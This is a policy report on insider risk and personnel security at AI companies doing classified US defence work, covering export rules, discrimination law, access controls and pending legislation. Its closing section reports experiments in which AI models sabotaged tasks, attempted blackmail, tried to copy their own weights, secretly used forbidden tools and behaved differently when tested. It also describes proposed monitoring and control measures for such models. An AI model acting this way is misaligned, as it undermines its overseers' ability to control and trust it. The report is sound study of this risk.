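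When the rules require a licence, each application covers one person. The company submits the employee's résumé, and officials judge the risk that the technology will reach people who aren't authorised to have it. They may make approval conditional on the control plan. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the licence is granted. Exceptions in the EAR let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries without applying, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

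### Three employees at one company

Suppose an American laboratory employs a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, a German engineer on a work visa, and a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The laboratory sells a commercial model and is testing a stronger, unreleased one.

The permanent resident trains the new model and can copy its weights. Export law does not restrict this access, because permanent residents are not foreign persons under either set of rules. A letter like the one of June 2026 would not apply either. The laboratory may still want to vet this employee as thoroughly as a citizen with the same access. Linwei Ding was also a permanent resident when he worked at Google.

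The German engineer also has access to the weights, which is probably a release of technology to Germany. This ordinarily needs no licence, because general-purpose model weights are not on any list. If Commerce sent the laboratory a letter covering the new model, the engineer would have to stop work on it that day. If the engineer moved to a military project and needed technical data about a missile, the laboratory would first need permission from the State Department.

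The third employee runs cyber tests. They cannot open the weights, but they ask the unreleased model to find flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Typing the prompts is probably not an export. Receiving the answers is more likely to be one, because Commerce controls exports of some technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for work such as reporting a flaw to the software's maker. The laboratory could apply for a licence and assign the tester to other work while it waited.

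A licence from Commerce would not fully solve the problem. The laboratory cannot always know in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR, and the State Department, which issues ITAR licences, has a policy of refusing them for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that a company may have to keep such employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers. Those employees could still use the model for other work, such as measuring how well it writes ordinary code, with the results logged.

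### When caution becomes discrimination

American law often forbids the simpler rule of hiring only US citizens for jobs with access to a model's weights. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with at least four staff from rejecting or dismissing "protected individuals" because of their citizenship status. These include citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Employers can restrict jobs by citizenship status when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

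Both sets of export regulations use the act's list of protected individuals to define who is not a foreign person. Refugees are on that list, so the regulations do not require an employer to exclude them.

The Justice Department has pursued several employers over citizenship restrictions that it attributed to a misunderstanding of the export rules. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after it kept non-citizens and Americans with a second nationality off a project that involved ITAR documents. In 2019 Honda Aircraft agreed to pay $44,626 over at least 25 job advertisements that set unlawful citizenship requirements.

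General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after it combined its export checks with the check that every American employer makes on a new employee's right to work, and required permanent residents to show a foreign passport. The Justice Department advised employers that they may ask about citizenship for export purposes but should keep the two checks separate.

The largest dispute involved SpaceX, now one of the eight companies with an agreement for classified networks. In August 2023 the department sued the company, alleging that between 2018 and 2022 it had discouraged and rejected refugees and people with asylum, and had told applicants that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. SpaceX challenged the administrative judges who would have heard the case, and a federal court in Texas halted the proceedings. The department dropped the case in February 2025,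 so no judge ruled on whether the company had discriminated.

The German engineer and the Chinese tester have less protection, because people on work visas are not protected individuals under the act. But they can invoke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids national-origin discrimination in hiring and in the conditions of a job. A company could fairly easily defend barring the tester from one test because of a licensing rule, but it would struggle to defend barring everyone of Chinese origin, including American citizens, from the model. Senators Grassley and Banks asked AI companies in April which roles were closed to Chinese nationals. A company that closed a role to all Chinese citizens, including permanent residents, could break the law unless a statute or government contract required it.

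The penalties nevertheless encourage companies to exclude too many people. The discrimination settlements were small for large employers, while a wilful breach of the EAR can bring a $1 million fine and up to 20 years in prison. A lawyer who has to advise quickly, as Anthropic's did on the evening of 12 June, has good reason to recommend locking out anyone whose status is uncertain.

Screening for contacts and conduct reduces this problem but does not remove it, because questions about family, travel and business in China will affect Chinese Americans more than most of their colleagues. A company is safer if it asks everyone in a sensitive role the same questions, citizens included, and records why any answer affected a person's access.

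## Can open research and a multinational staff be reconciled with secret work?

A company that barred every foreign researcher from its models would risk breaking discrimination law and would struggle to replace them. Georgetown estimated in 2023 that about 70 percent of leading researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated, but the estimate does not show where they come from or how many stay.

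### Where the researchers come from

Most of the detailed counts use authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a sample of 675 authors from 2019 and uses the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for their origin. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent earned that degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in Europe and India. By 2022, graduates of Chinese universities made up 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations, according to Paulson Institute figures in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

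The country where researchers took their first degree does not establish their citizenship, and counts based on conference papers miss people whose employers no longer let them publish. The companies do not release figures on their own staff. Some evidence came in June 2025, when Meta named 11 researchers who were joining its new Superintelligence Lab. Metz and Tan (2025), *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reported from an internal memo that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China.

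Most Chinese researchers already in the country have stayed. The 2019 sample included 100 Chinese-origin authors at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of them were still at American institutions in 2025, 41 of them in companies. Ten had moved to China and three elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Departures over a whole career are more common. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) uses later publications to trace people who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 1980 and 2019.

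Fewer new researchers seem to be arriving from China. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to a count by The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Of the authors educated in China, about 30 percent were still there in 2019, 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025, according to Military Times. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2019 figure at 37 percent, so the methods differ, but method alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

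DeepSeek shows that a Chinese AI developer can now succeed without relying mainly on researchers with experience abroad. The Hoover Institution traced the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never worked or studied outside China. Most of those who trained in the United States had returned to China. An American company that lost its Chinese researchers could not count on others coming to replace them.

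### Why open research is lawful

President Reagan set the basic policy in 1985, after several years of argument over whether the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. His National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it. Researchers may publish whatever the government leaves unclassified, unless a statute provides otherwise.

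The directive covers federally funded research, so a company that funds its own research relies on the export rules instead. The EAR do not apply to most published technology and software, such as material on a website open to everyone. They also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A Chinese engineer can therefore work on such a project without a deemed-export licence, even before the paper appears.

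Model weights can also count as published if a company lets anyone download them and pass them on. Even the short-lived export control of January 2025 did not cover such weights. The odd result is that a company might need a licence to show a controlled file to one foreign employee but, in most cases, not to publish the same file.

A company that does secret work can lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research. Research no longer qualifies once the researchers accept limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. An AI company that signs a military contract letting officials block a paper therefore has to work out whether any technology in the project is controlled and which foreign colleagues may see it. The exemption under the arms-export rules (ITAR) is narrower still, because it covers only fundamental research at American universities and colleges.

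### What developers publish and what they hold back

The leading American companies publish much less than the law allows. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper anyone could use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important.

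AI companies are more open about how their models behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they train their models to follow, and the leading developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also release test results, though Toner notes that each company chooses when and in what form. OpenAI released the weights of two smaller models in August 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep the weights of their strongest models secret.

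Toner argues that the information the public most needs overlaps little with what a rival would want to steal. She proposes that companies disclose test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how far they use AI to do their own research. They could keep model designs, training recipes and datasets private. This division is sensible, but the details of tests for biological or cyber weapons may need protection too.

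A company can release its models' weights and still do secret work. Reflection, one of the eight companies with an agreement for classified networks, set out to build models that anyone can download. A government can copy such a model onto its own machines and run it without help from the company's staff. But a hostile state can download the same weights and look for weaknesses for as long as it likes.

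### The case for keeping some nationals out

The strongest argument for restriction is based on Chinese citizens' legal obligations and does not assume that Chinese researchers are disloyal. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary at the Department of Energy, went further at a February 2025 hearing, saying that Chinese citizens must hand over all information when the state directs them to (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025).

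The article is more general than that, and a Chinese court would have trouble punishing an engineer in San Francisco who refused. But officials in China can pressure the engineer's parents, and the report that senators cited to AI companies in April describes such pressure.

Since earlier in 2026, Beijing has limited foreign travel by leading AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. These rules, which apply to people who work in China, show that the state is willing to restrict relatives to protect technology, but they are not evidence that it is coercing engineers in California.

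Vetting is poorly suited to this danger because it cannot detect pressure that has not begun. An engineer with a spotless record might pass and then receive a threatening call two years later. Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, testified at the 2025 hearing that China gathers technology through scientists, business people and students, while American defences mainly target intelligence officers and illegal acts.

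### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic

In March 2026, the Department of Defense presented Anthropic's Chinese employees as a security risk in a declaration for the lawsuit over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk. The department accepted that other AI developers face a similar risk but said that those developers' security practices reduce it.

The argument depends mostly on how Anthropic compares with other developers, because they recruit from the same pool of researchers. If good security can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, employees' nationality does not determine whether a company is safe. The department would have to show that Anthropic's security was worse than its competitors'.

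Public information does not show whether open research and a multinational staff can be reconciled with secret work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation of several companies. OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and has hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff, and says it vets personnel strictly and controls access. These accounts come from the companies or from people familiar with their plans, and are too general to rank the companies.

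The department's own conduct also weakens the claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. By the August ruling, the only factor specific to Anthropic that the department still relied on was its lack of trust in the company, which it based on their public dispute.

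Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the claim about foreign staff in a sworn declaration. According to AIChief, he said Anthropic personnel go through the government's security clearance process. He added that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared personnel to develop its models for classified networks. This is a good answer for the team that builds those models, but it barely addresses the concern about Chinese nationals elsewhere in the company, who are not eligible for ordinary clearances.

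### The case against exclusion

Excluding people can lead them to take their knowledge to the country the rule is meant to guard against. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. American officials withdrew his clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties, and he left for China in 1955, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. An AI researcher who lost access today would likewise still know the methods they had learned, and Chinese employers can offer far better work than they could a decade ago.

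Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out at the 2025 hearing that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the atomic bomb, came from countries that the United States was fighting. He also said that international students earn 60 percent of the country's doctorates in computer science. He did not oppose scrutiny of people from countries of concern, but wanted safeguards that would still let them come.

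Nationality is also a weak guide to who is a spy. Suppose that the invented company with 3,000 staff and three foreign agents employs 500 Chinese nationals, and that two of the agents are among them. A Chinese employee's chance of being an agent is then 1 in 250, four times the company average. Barring all 500 would stop two agents but also exclude 498 innocent people, and the third agent would keep working. The background check in the earlier example raised the odds about sixteenfold, so on these assumptions it would be a much better guide.

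Supporters of restriction can reply that a company could keep the 500 away from only the few tasks where theft would do the most damage, since even a small chance of it may be too much there. That is a reasonable defence of narrow limits, but not of a general ban on access to frontier models.

Investigators who rely on ties to China can make unfounded accusations, as happened under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage. About 30 percent of its 77 cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding, Military Times reports. Often the rules had not required disclosure, or the partner or funding did not exist. But some accusations were sound. For example, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

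Surveys suggest that the effects spread well beyond the people charged. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022. About 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and those who had thought about leaving may not actually leave.

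Studies covering many disciplines found that departures to China rose sharply. Pandemic travel rules, visa delays and better jobs in China also influenced departures in those years, so it is hard to tell how many people left because of the prosecutions. Most of the AI researchers in the 2019 sample stayed despite the prosecutions. That is somewhat reassuring about people who already have careers in the United States, but it does not show how many students decided not to come.

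### How the national laboratories handle foreign scientists

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories face a problem similar to the AI companies' because they do open science and nuclear weapons work within one organisation. When Dabbar took office in the first Trump administration, department policy let its researchers also hold paid jobs in China. He and his colleagues banned researchers from joining foreign recruitment programmes. They also drew up a technology risk matrix, which restricts work with certain countries in the most advanced fields but leaves other fields open.

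By the time of the hearing, the strictest rule, a ban on nationals of adversary countries, covered only the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Dabbar suggested extending it to all 17. Only an under secretary could approve exceptions at the other 14, and Congress could inspect a list of them. Heinrich wanted to hear first from current officials about how recent security laws were working. He also objected to discussing the laboratories' weaknesses in public.

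An AI company could copy the risk matrix more easily than the ban. The laboratories can set aside whole sites for weapons design, but at an AI company many of the same people usually train both the model it sells to the public and the one it adapts for secret networks. A matrix would let the company restrict particular work, such as testing how well a model can design weapons, without barring some staff from the whole research department.

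### Screening research grants with two people

The Department of Defense also funds a great deal of open university research, and must check whether the recipients have undisclosed ties to hostile states. Its inspector general reported in May 2025 that two people oversaw these checks for more than 27,000 awards. About 80 percent of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal a conflict of interest. The Air Force and DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, had not carried out required annual checks for membership of banned recruitment programmes.

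In January 2026 the department ordered its AI office to find tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring. It also ordered a shared database of research grants and a year-long assessment of the damage from selected projects.

Software can check thousands of names against a blacklist, but it can also repeat human mistakes faster. In September 2025 the Republican-led House committee on China, which had used AI tools, alleged in a report that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives found errors in the report. For example, the committee named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine papers when the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. The committee also treated a Chinese paper as Pentagon-funded because it cited Pentagon-funded work.

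David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, defends using automation to direct human analysts to the cases that matter, provided the analysts make the decision. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants tighter research security, would limit software to simple tasks and hire more people who know the language and the rules. Both positions are compatible with using AI to sort cases. The department has refused to say what criteria its screening uses or how it weighs them, which makes it hard for a researcher to correct a false match.

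### Ways to keep secret work apart

Companies can combine the following arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it separates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared subsidiary | Classified contracts from the parent company | Duplicate managers, staff and systems |
| Cleared team inside the company | A group of citizens from their uncleared colleagues | Scarce staff and long waits for clearances |
| Model handed to the government | The running model from everyone at the company | The company cannot see or repair faults directly |
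| Limits on some nationals | Particular projects from particular employees | Lost expertise, resentment and legal risk |

A cleared subsidiary has its own officers and premises, and the parent's board can formally exclude the parent from classified information. Foreign-owned defence firms have worked this way for decades. Google sells to governments through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, but other parts of the group train its models. Although the subsidiary can protect what it learns from its military customer, the main weakness of this arrangement for an AI company is that someone may have tampered with the model before the subsidiary received it.

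A cleared team can do more if it takes part in the training. Anthropic has done this with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Ramasamy says cleared staff developed the classified models, but it is unclear how much of that work builds on the commercial version, which a multinational staff produces. Training a separate frontier model from scratch with only cleared citizens would end any reliance on the multinational staff, but the company would have to pay for a second enormous training run and do without many of its best researchers.

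A company can protect the government's secrets by handing over the finished model. According to the court's findings, Anthropic gives Claude to the department or to a main contractor and then has no access to it, so the company cannot see what officials type, change the model or switch it off. A deployed model does not change on its own, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for use.

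A spy at the company could learn nothing about military operations from a model that runs on the department's own systems. The remaining danger is in the next version the company delivers. The department relied on this risk in court, arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. The judge found no basis for suspecting the company of planning one. Many suppliers of defence software could in principle deliver such an update, and so could a single insider without the company's knowledge. Testing reduces this risk but cannot rule out rare hidden behaviour.

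Restricting staff by nationality does the least damage when the project is small and easy to define. Just Security suggests keeping Chinese nationals out of weapons-related tests, and this would affect few people. A company that extended the restriction to all model training would lose much more expertise.

A company can also limit access to the people working on a project, regardless of where they were born. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named for the lab were born in China. They have access because they work on the project, while most of Meta's American employees do not. The rule reduces the number of people who could leak the lab's research, but it offers no protection against leaks by the lab's own members.

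## How are people watched and limited once they have access?

Even when secret work is kept separate, some people have access to it, and one of them may steal or sabotage it. Companies with a facility clearance must therefore run an insider-risk programme. The programme is only required to cover cleared staff, however, and most of the people who train AI models have no clearance.

### What a cleared contractor must run

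The duties come from the industrial security rule, part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It took effect in February 2021 and gave contractors six months to comply, according to Boston College's *Insider Threats Program*. A company must first appoint a senior official to set up and run its insider-threat programme. NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the firms it oversees, specifies that this official must be a US citizen and an employee of the company. The facility security officer, who supervises the protection of classified information, must also take part, according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Related companies may share a programme, but it has to work at each cleared site.

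The company must also train the people who run the programme and everyone with a clearance, and repeat the training later. It has to monitor what users do on every classified computer system, inspect its own programme once a year, and tell the government when it detects an insider threat.

DCSA checks that these basic elements exist. DCSA's *Insider Threat* describes plans to also judge how mature a programme is, including how the company combines and analyses what it learns. This matters because a company can appoint the official, give the course and switch on the logs without showing that it would catch anyone with them.

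Very little of this applies to the research side of an AI company. DCSA's *ISL 2016-02* (2016), a letter explaining the requirements to contractors, defines an insider as cleared personnel with authorised access to government or company resources, so a researcher without a clearance is not an insider. Even for a cleared engineer, harm to company information counts only so far as it affects the company's duty to protect classified information. The theft of a commercial model's weights, which are not classified, might therefore not count.

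The monitoring duty also covers only classified systems, so a laboratory can comply fully and still decide for itself how closely to watch the people who build its models. The same limit applies to the government's own duty to monitor its networks. Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks* points out that orders from 2011 and 2014 made agencies monitor users on classified networks, with no equivalent for unclassified ones.

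### Limiting what one person can do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, starts its *Foundational Security Practices* from "least privilege", which means giving people and programs only the access their work needs. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) want companies to count separately how many people can query an internal model, retrain it and access its weights.

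They also want a count of the people who can use versions of a model with reduced safety filters, which developers keep for testing. Someone with access to such a version can do harm without stealing anything, for example by asking it for help with a cyber-attack. The weights of retired models also need protecting if the models are still highly capable.

Two-person approval protects against a lone thief and against honest mistakes. Its protection against two insiders working together depends on how the approver is chosen. Suppose 100 engineers can approve a copy of the weights, and two of them secretly work for the same foreign service. If the person making a request can choose the approver, the two agents can approve each other's requests. If software picks the approver at random, a request from one agent has only a 1 in 99 chance of going to the other. Otherwise it goes to an honest colleague,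 but the rule still fails if that colleague approves the request without reading it.

Companies can also separate projects and duties so that no single person or team can carry out an operation that affects the whole system. For example, an engineer who designs a training method may never need access to the finished weights. This limits how much one insider can steal or sabotage, but it doesn't protect the part of the work that insider handles.

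Limits on outbound data protect model weights particularly well because the files are large. If a company lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the system that holds a one-terabyte model, a thief needs 100 days to move the whole file. The limit would hardly slow down someone like Linwei Ding, who took documents, and it can't stop researchers from taking what they remember.

Logging discourages theft and helps investigators reconstruct it, but it records so many events that even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day when Ding worked there. If such software wrongly flagged only one event in 100,000, it would produce 60 false alarms a day, or about 22,000 a year. A security team can set the software to flag fewer events but will then miss more thefts, the same trade-off examiners face with lie-detector tests.

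### Guarding against sabotage

Limits on access and on what can be sent out mainly prevent theft, but a saboteur wants to change something inside the company. Delaney and colleagues list what such a person could corrupt: the training code, artificially generated training data, the exercises and tests a model learns from, and the AI systems that grade the model's answers. The damage could grow because companies use one model to help build the next.

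The usual defence is for a second person to review each change before it takes effect. This works better for code than for data, because an engineer can read 50 altered lines of a program but nobody can read a million new training examples. For data, a company also needs a record of who added what and when. Review would probably stop a crude attack like the one ByteDance alleges its intern carried out. It is less likely to catch a few poisoned examples that each look normal.

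### When people leave or come under pressure

The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping records of staff permissions up to date, but its list includes no procedure for departing staff. This omission is surprising, given Ding's downloads shortly before he resigned. A company can end a person's access to sensitive systems on the day they give notice, and collect their laptop before they can wipe it. But a thief can finish copying files before resigning, so a review of the person's file transfers over the previous months is likely to reveal more than a quick lockout.

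Delaney and colleagues also recommend a confidential channel for employees who think someone is targeting them, and training in how to recognise coercion. These measures could help with pressure that begins after vetting. Employees will use the channel only if they can report a threat without losing their jobs, so if a company removed everyone who came under pressure, employees would soon stop reporting it.

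### How secure the developers say they are

In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a company could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies;
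5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

An insider acting alone belongs at the third level, but one working with a foreign intelligence service could draw on the resources of the fourth or fifth level.

Anthropic uses its own scale and has applied the third level, ASL-3. In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the company acknowledges that ASL-3 is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders" and that defending against them would take more investment than it had yet made. Delaney and colleagues take the phrase to include people who collaborate with a state's intelligence service. Military customers have most reason to fear this kind of insider.

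OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's framework describes protections for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Both documents state the companies' aims but do not show how well the protections work or which attackers they would stop.

The law does not require a clearer answer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers of frontier models publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, but set no minimum standard for the plan. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to give regulators the details in a confidential annex, since a published description could help a thief. That is sensible,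 but a customer without access to the annex has to rely on the company's word.

### What section 1513 would add

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 could extend federal security rules to AI companies' research work. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts an AI system for the Department of Defense. The definition of a system includes its weights, training data and methods, so the rules could cover work at the developer's headquarters long before delivery.

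The insider clause mentions only the Defense Department's own workforce, but Congress told the Secretary of Defense to cover "all relevant aspects" of security, including theft, tampering, data poisoning, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The Secretary could therefore require a vendor to use two-person approval or access logs to protect against theft, without relying on the insider clause.

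The Secretary must make protection proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, give priority to the most capable systems, and fit the requirements to each company's task. A firm that only hosts a finished model would therefore not face the same demands as the one that trained it. Proportionality is harder to apply when one model has many uses. If a developer sells the same model for summarising maintenance manuals and for finding flaws in enemy software, a thief who steals the model file gets both abilities, so the file needs the protection that suits the more dangerous use.

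Congress wanted the trade-off between security and the speed of AI development to be transparent, but it did not explain how to compare the two. The comparison may favour lighter rules than the risk justifies, because engineers notice the hours they spend waiting for approval but nobody can count the thefts a rule prevented.

The Secretary had 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to send Congress a progress report. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* later noted that the date had passed. By early December the department did not appear to have published the report or the framework, though it could have briefed the committees privately. A companion provision, section 1512, called for a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI and a report by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

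How companies qualify for contracts has also become less certain. Congress wanted the department to build on existing schemes as far as possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). On 13 July the department suspended CMMC's second phase, in which outside assessors would have inspected many contractors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers may for now require only self-assessments, although contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements.

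The department called the programme "structurally incompatible" with its need to add suppliers quickly, according to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026). The department's 60-day review has ended, but recommendations are still pending, according to *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended*, a page from the compliance firm Bright Defense.

The Secretary can still put AI security rules directly into the procurement regulations. If the rules come through CMMC in its present form, companies will assess their own compliance. Self-assessment is a weak test of insider controls. In 2022, for example, while Ding was uploading Google's files, the company could truthfully have reported that it logged employees' activity on an enormous scale.

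Two proposals in Congress rely more on reporting and advice. The bill that Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced in September would require large AI contractors to disclose who can reach their model weights. According to Vincent, contractors would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. Representative Ronny Jackson's June amendment, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have the department advise AI contractors on vetting, access and monitoring, but expressly leaves them free to ignore the advice. Both proposals could help the government learn more about its suppliers, but neither would require a company to limit anyone's access.

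### The price of watching people

Controls take time away from research. Suppose a laboratory has 200 engineers who each make ten requests a week that need a colleague's approval, and each approval takes 15 minutes. The approvals use 500 hours a week, about 6 percent of the engineers' working time. If the company requires approval only for moving weights or changing safeguards, and gets 20 such requests a week, approvals take only five hours. Separating projects can also hold back research, because researchers may repeat each other's failures or miss a useful result from another project, but this loss is harder to calculate.

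Companies also have a commercial reason to do less than national security requires. A theft by a foreign state could harm the whole country, but the company bears only part of the loss, and its rivals may spend less on security. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked government partnerships with AI companies sixth in importance, partly because public money could pay for measures no single company can justify.

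Monitoring can also damage trust. Engineers who feel under suspicion may leave for a less strict employer, and researchers of Chinese descent, many of whom already report feeling unsafe, have more reason than most to expect suspicion. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, argues that good personnel security should increase trust inside an organisation. Martin used to run the British government agency that advises on protective security. But the paper concedes that many of the field's established practices have little empirical evidence behind them. Supporters and critics of heavy monitoring are therefore both arguing largely from experience and plausible reasoning.

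The most awkward drawback of monitoring is that it can discourage whistleblowing, because a whistleblower and a leaker can look identical in the logs. Both open files outside their usual work, copy some of them and contact someone outside the company. An employee who discovers that the company protects its model weights poorly may say nothing, since gathering proof could set off an alarm.

In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Banks asked AI companies how they detect insider threats. Grassley had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act a year earlier. The bill would forbid retaliation against employees, former employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of the law. It would protect people who reasonably believed their reports were true, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*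 (2026). Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November.

Even if the bill passes, companies will have to decide who may read the logs and for what purpose. One reasonable safeguard would be to deny the insider-risk team access to reports made to regulators. Another would be to have any investigation of an employee who recently raised a concern reviewed by someone outside both the team and the employee's chain of command. These measures would make it harder to use security as a pretext for punishing a critic. A spy could try to exploit them by filing a complaint first, so the reviewer should be able to let an investigation continue.

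### Can an AI model be an insider?

Insider-risk programmes were designed to control people's access, but AI models now have some of that access too. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the government should treat a model in a sensitive role as a possible insider. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They define an insider by authorised access and by actions that can damage national security, whether or not the harm is intended.

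Models have the access, since they run on secret and top-secret networks, and personnel can use GenAI.mil to build AI agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The evidence of harmful action comes mainly from experiments, in which models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, tried to copy their own weights and secretly used forbidden tools. Pistillo and colleagues accept that behaviour in a contrived test does not show what a model will do at work, but they argue for preparing anyway because of what models have shown they can do.

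Existing rules mostly define an insider as a person, so nobody has to run an insider-risk programme for AI models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests in the setting where a model will be used, continuous monitoring that can block its actions, and further controls in case it gets past both. They also want a list of behaviours for which a model would lose its access, much as a person can lose a clearance under the adjudicative guidelines.

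Martin and Mercer describe how the usual checks might apply to AI models. Before deployment, an organisation could read a developer's published description of a model and its test results as a kind of CV, and treat the country where the model was built somewhat like a job applicant's nationality. A public body could keep records of past misconduct by AI systems. After deployment, the organisation would have to watch for "privilege creep", the gradual build-up of permissions that also happens when employees change jobs. A model might gain more access just by reporting that it cannot finish its task without it.

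A model is easier to check than a person in one respect, because testers can put it through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic has deliberately trained models to misbehave to find out whether its monitoring catches them. A company can use such tests to measure how often it detects misbehavior, whereas nobody knows what share of human spies a background check finds. The results are less reassuring if a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

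Other parts of the comparison with employees fail. A model has no debts, relatives or criminal record to investigate, and Martin and Mercer doubt that a language model's misleading answers reflect an intention to deceive. Fear of prison or dismissal does not restrain a model as it does most employees, so Martin and Mercer suggest aiming deterrence at outsiders who might manipulate the model. It is also unsettled who should be held responsible if a model causes harm.

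Two copies of one model are likely to share the same flaw or hidden behaviour, unlike two employees, who have different backgrounds and make different mistakes. Letting one copy approve another's actions would therefore add little security. Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different vendors to check one another, which helps only to the extent that those models don't share faults.

Models and people may cause the same harm, but several of the remedies differ, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable." For example, they classify a model's covert reports to outsiders as a potential leak, while Congress is considering a law to protect employees who make similar reports.

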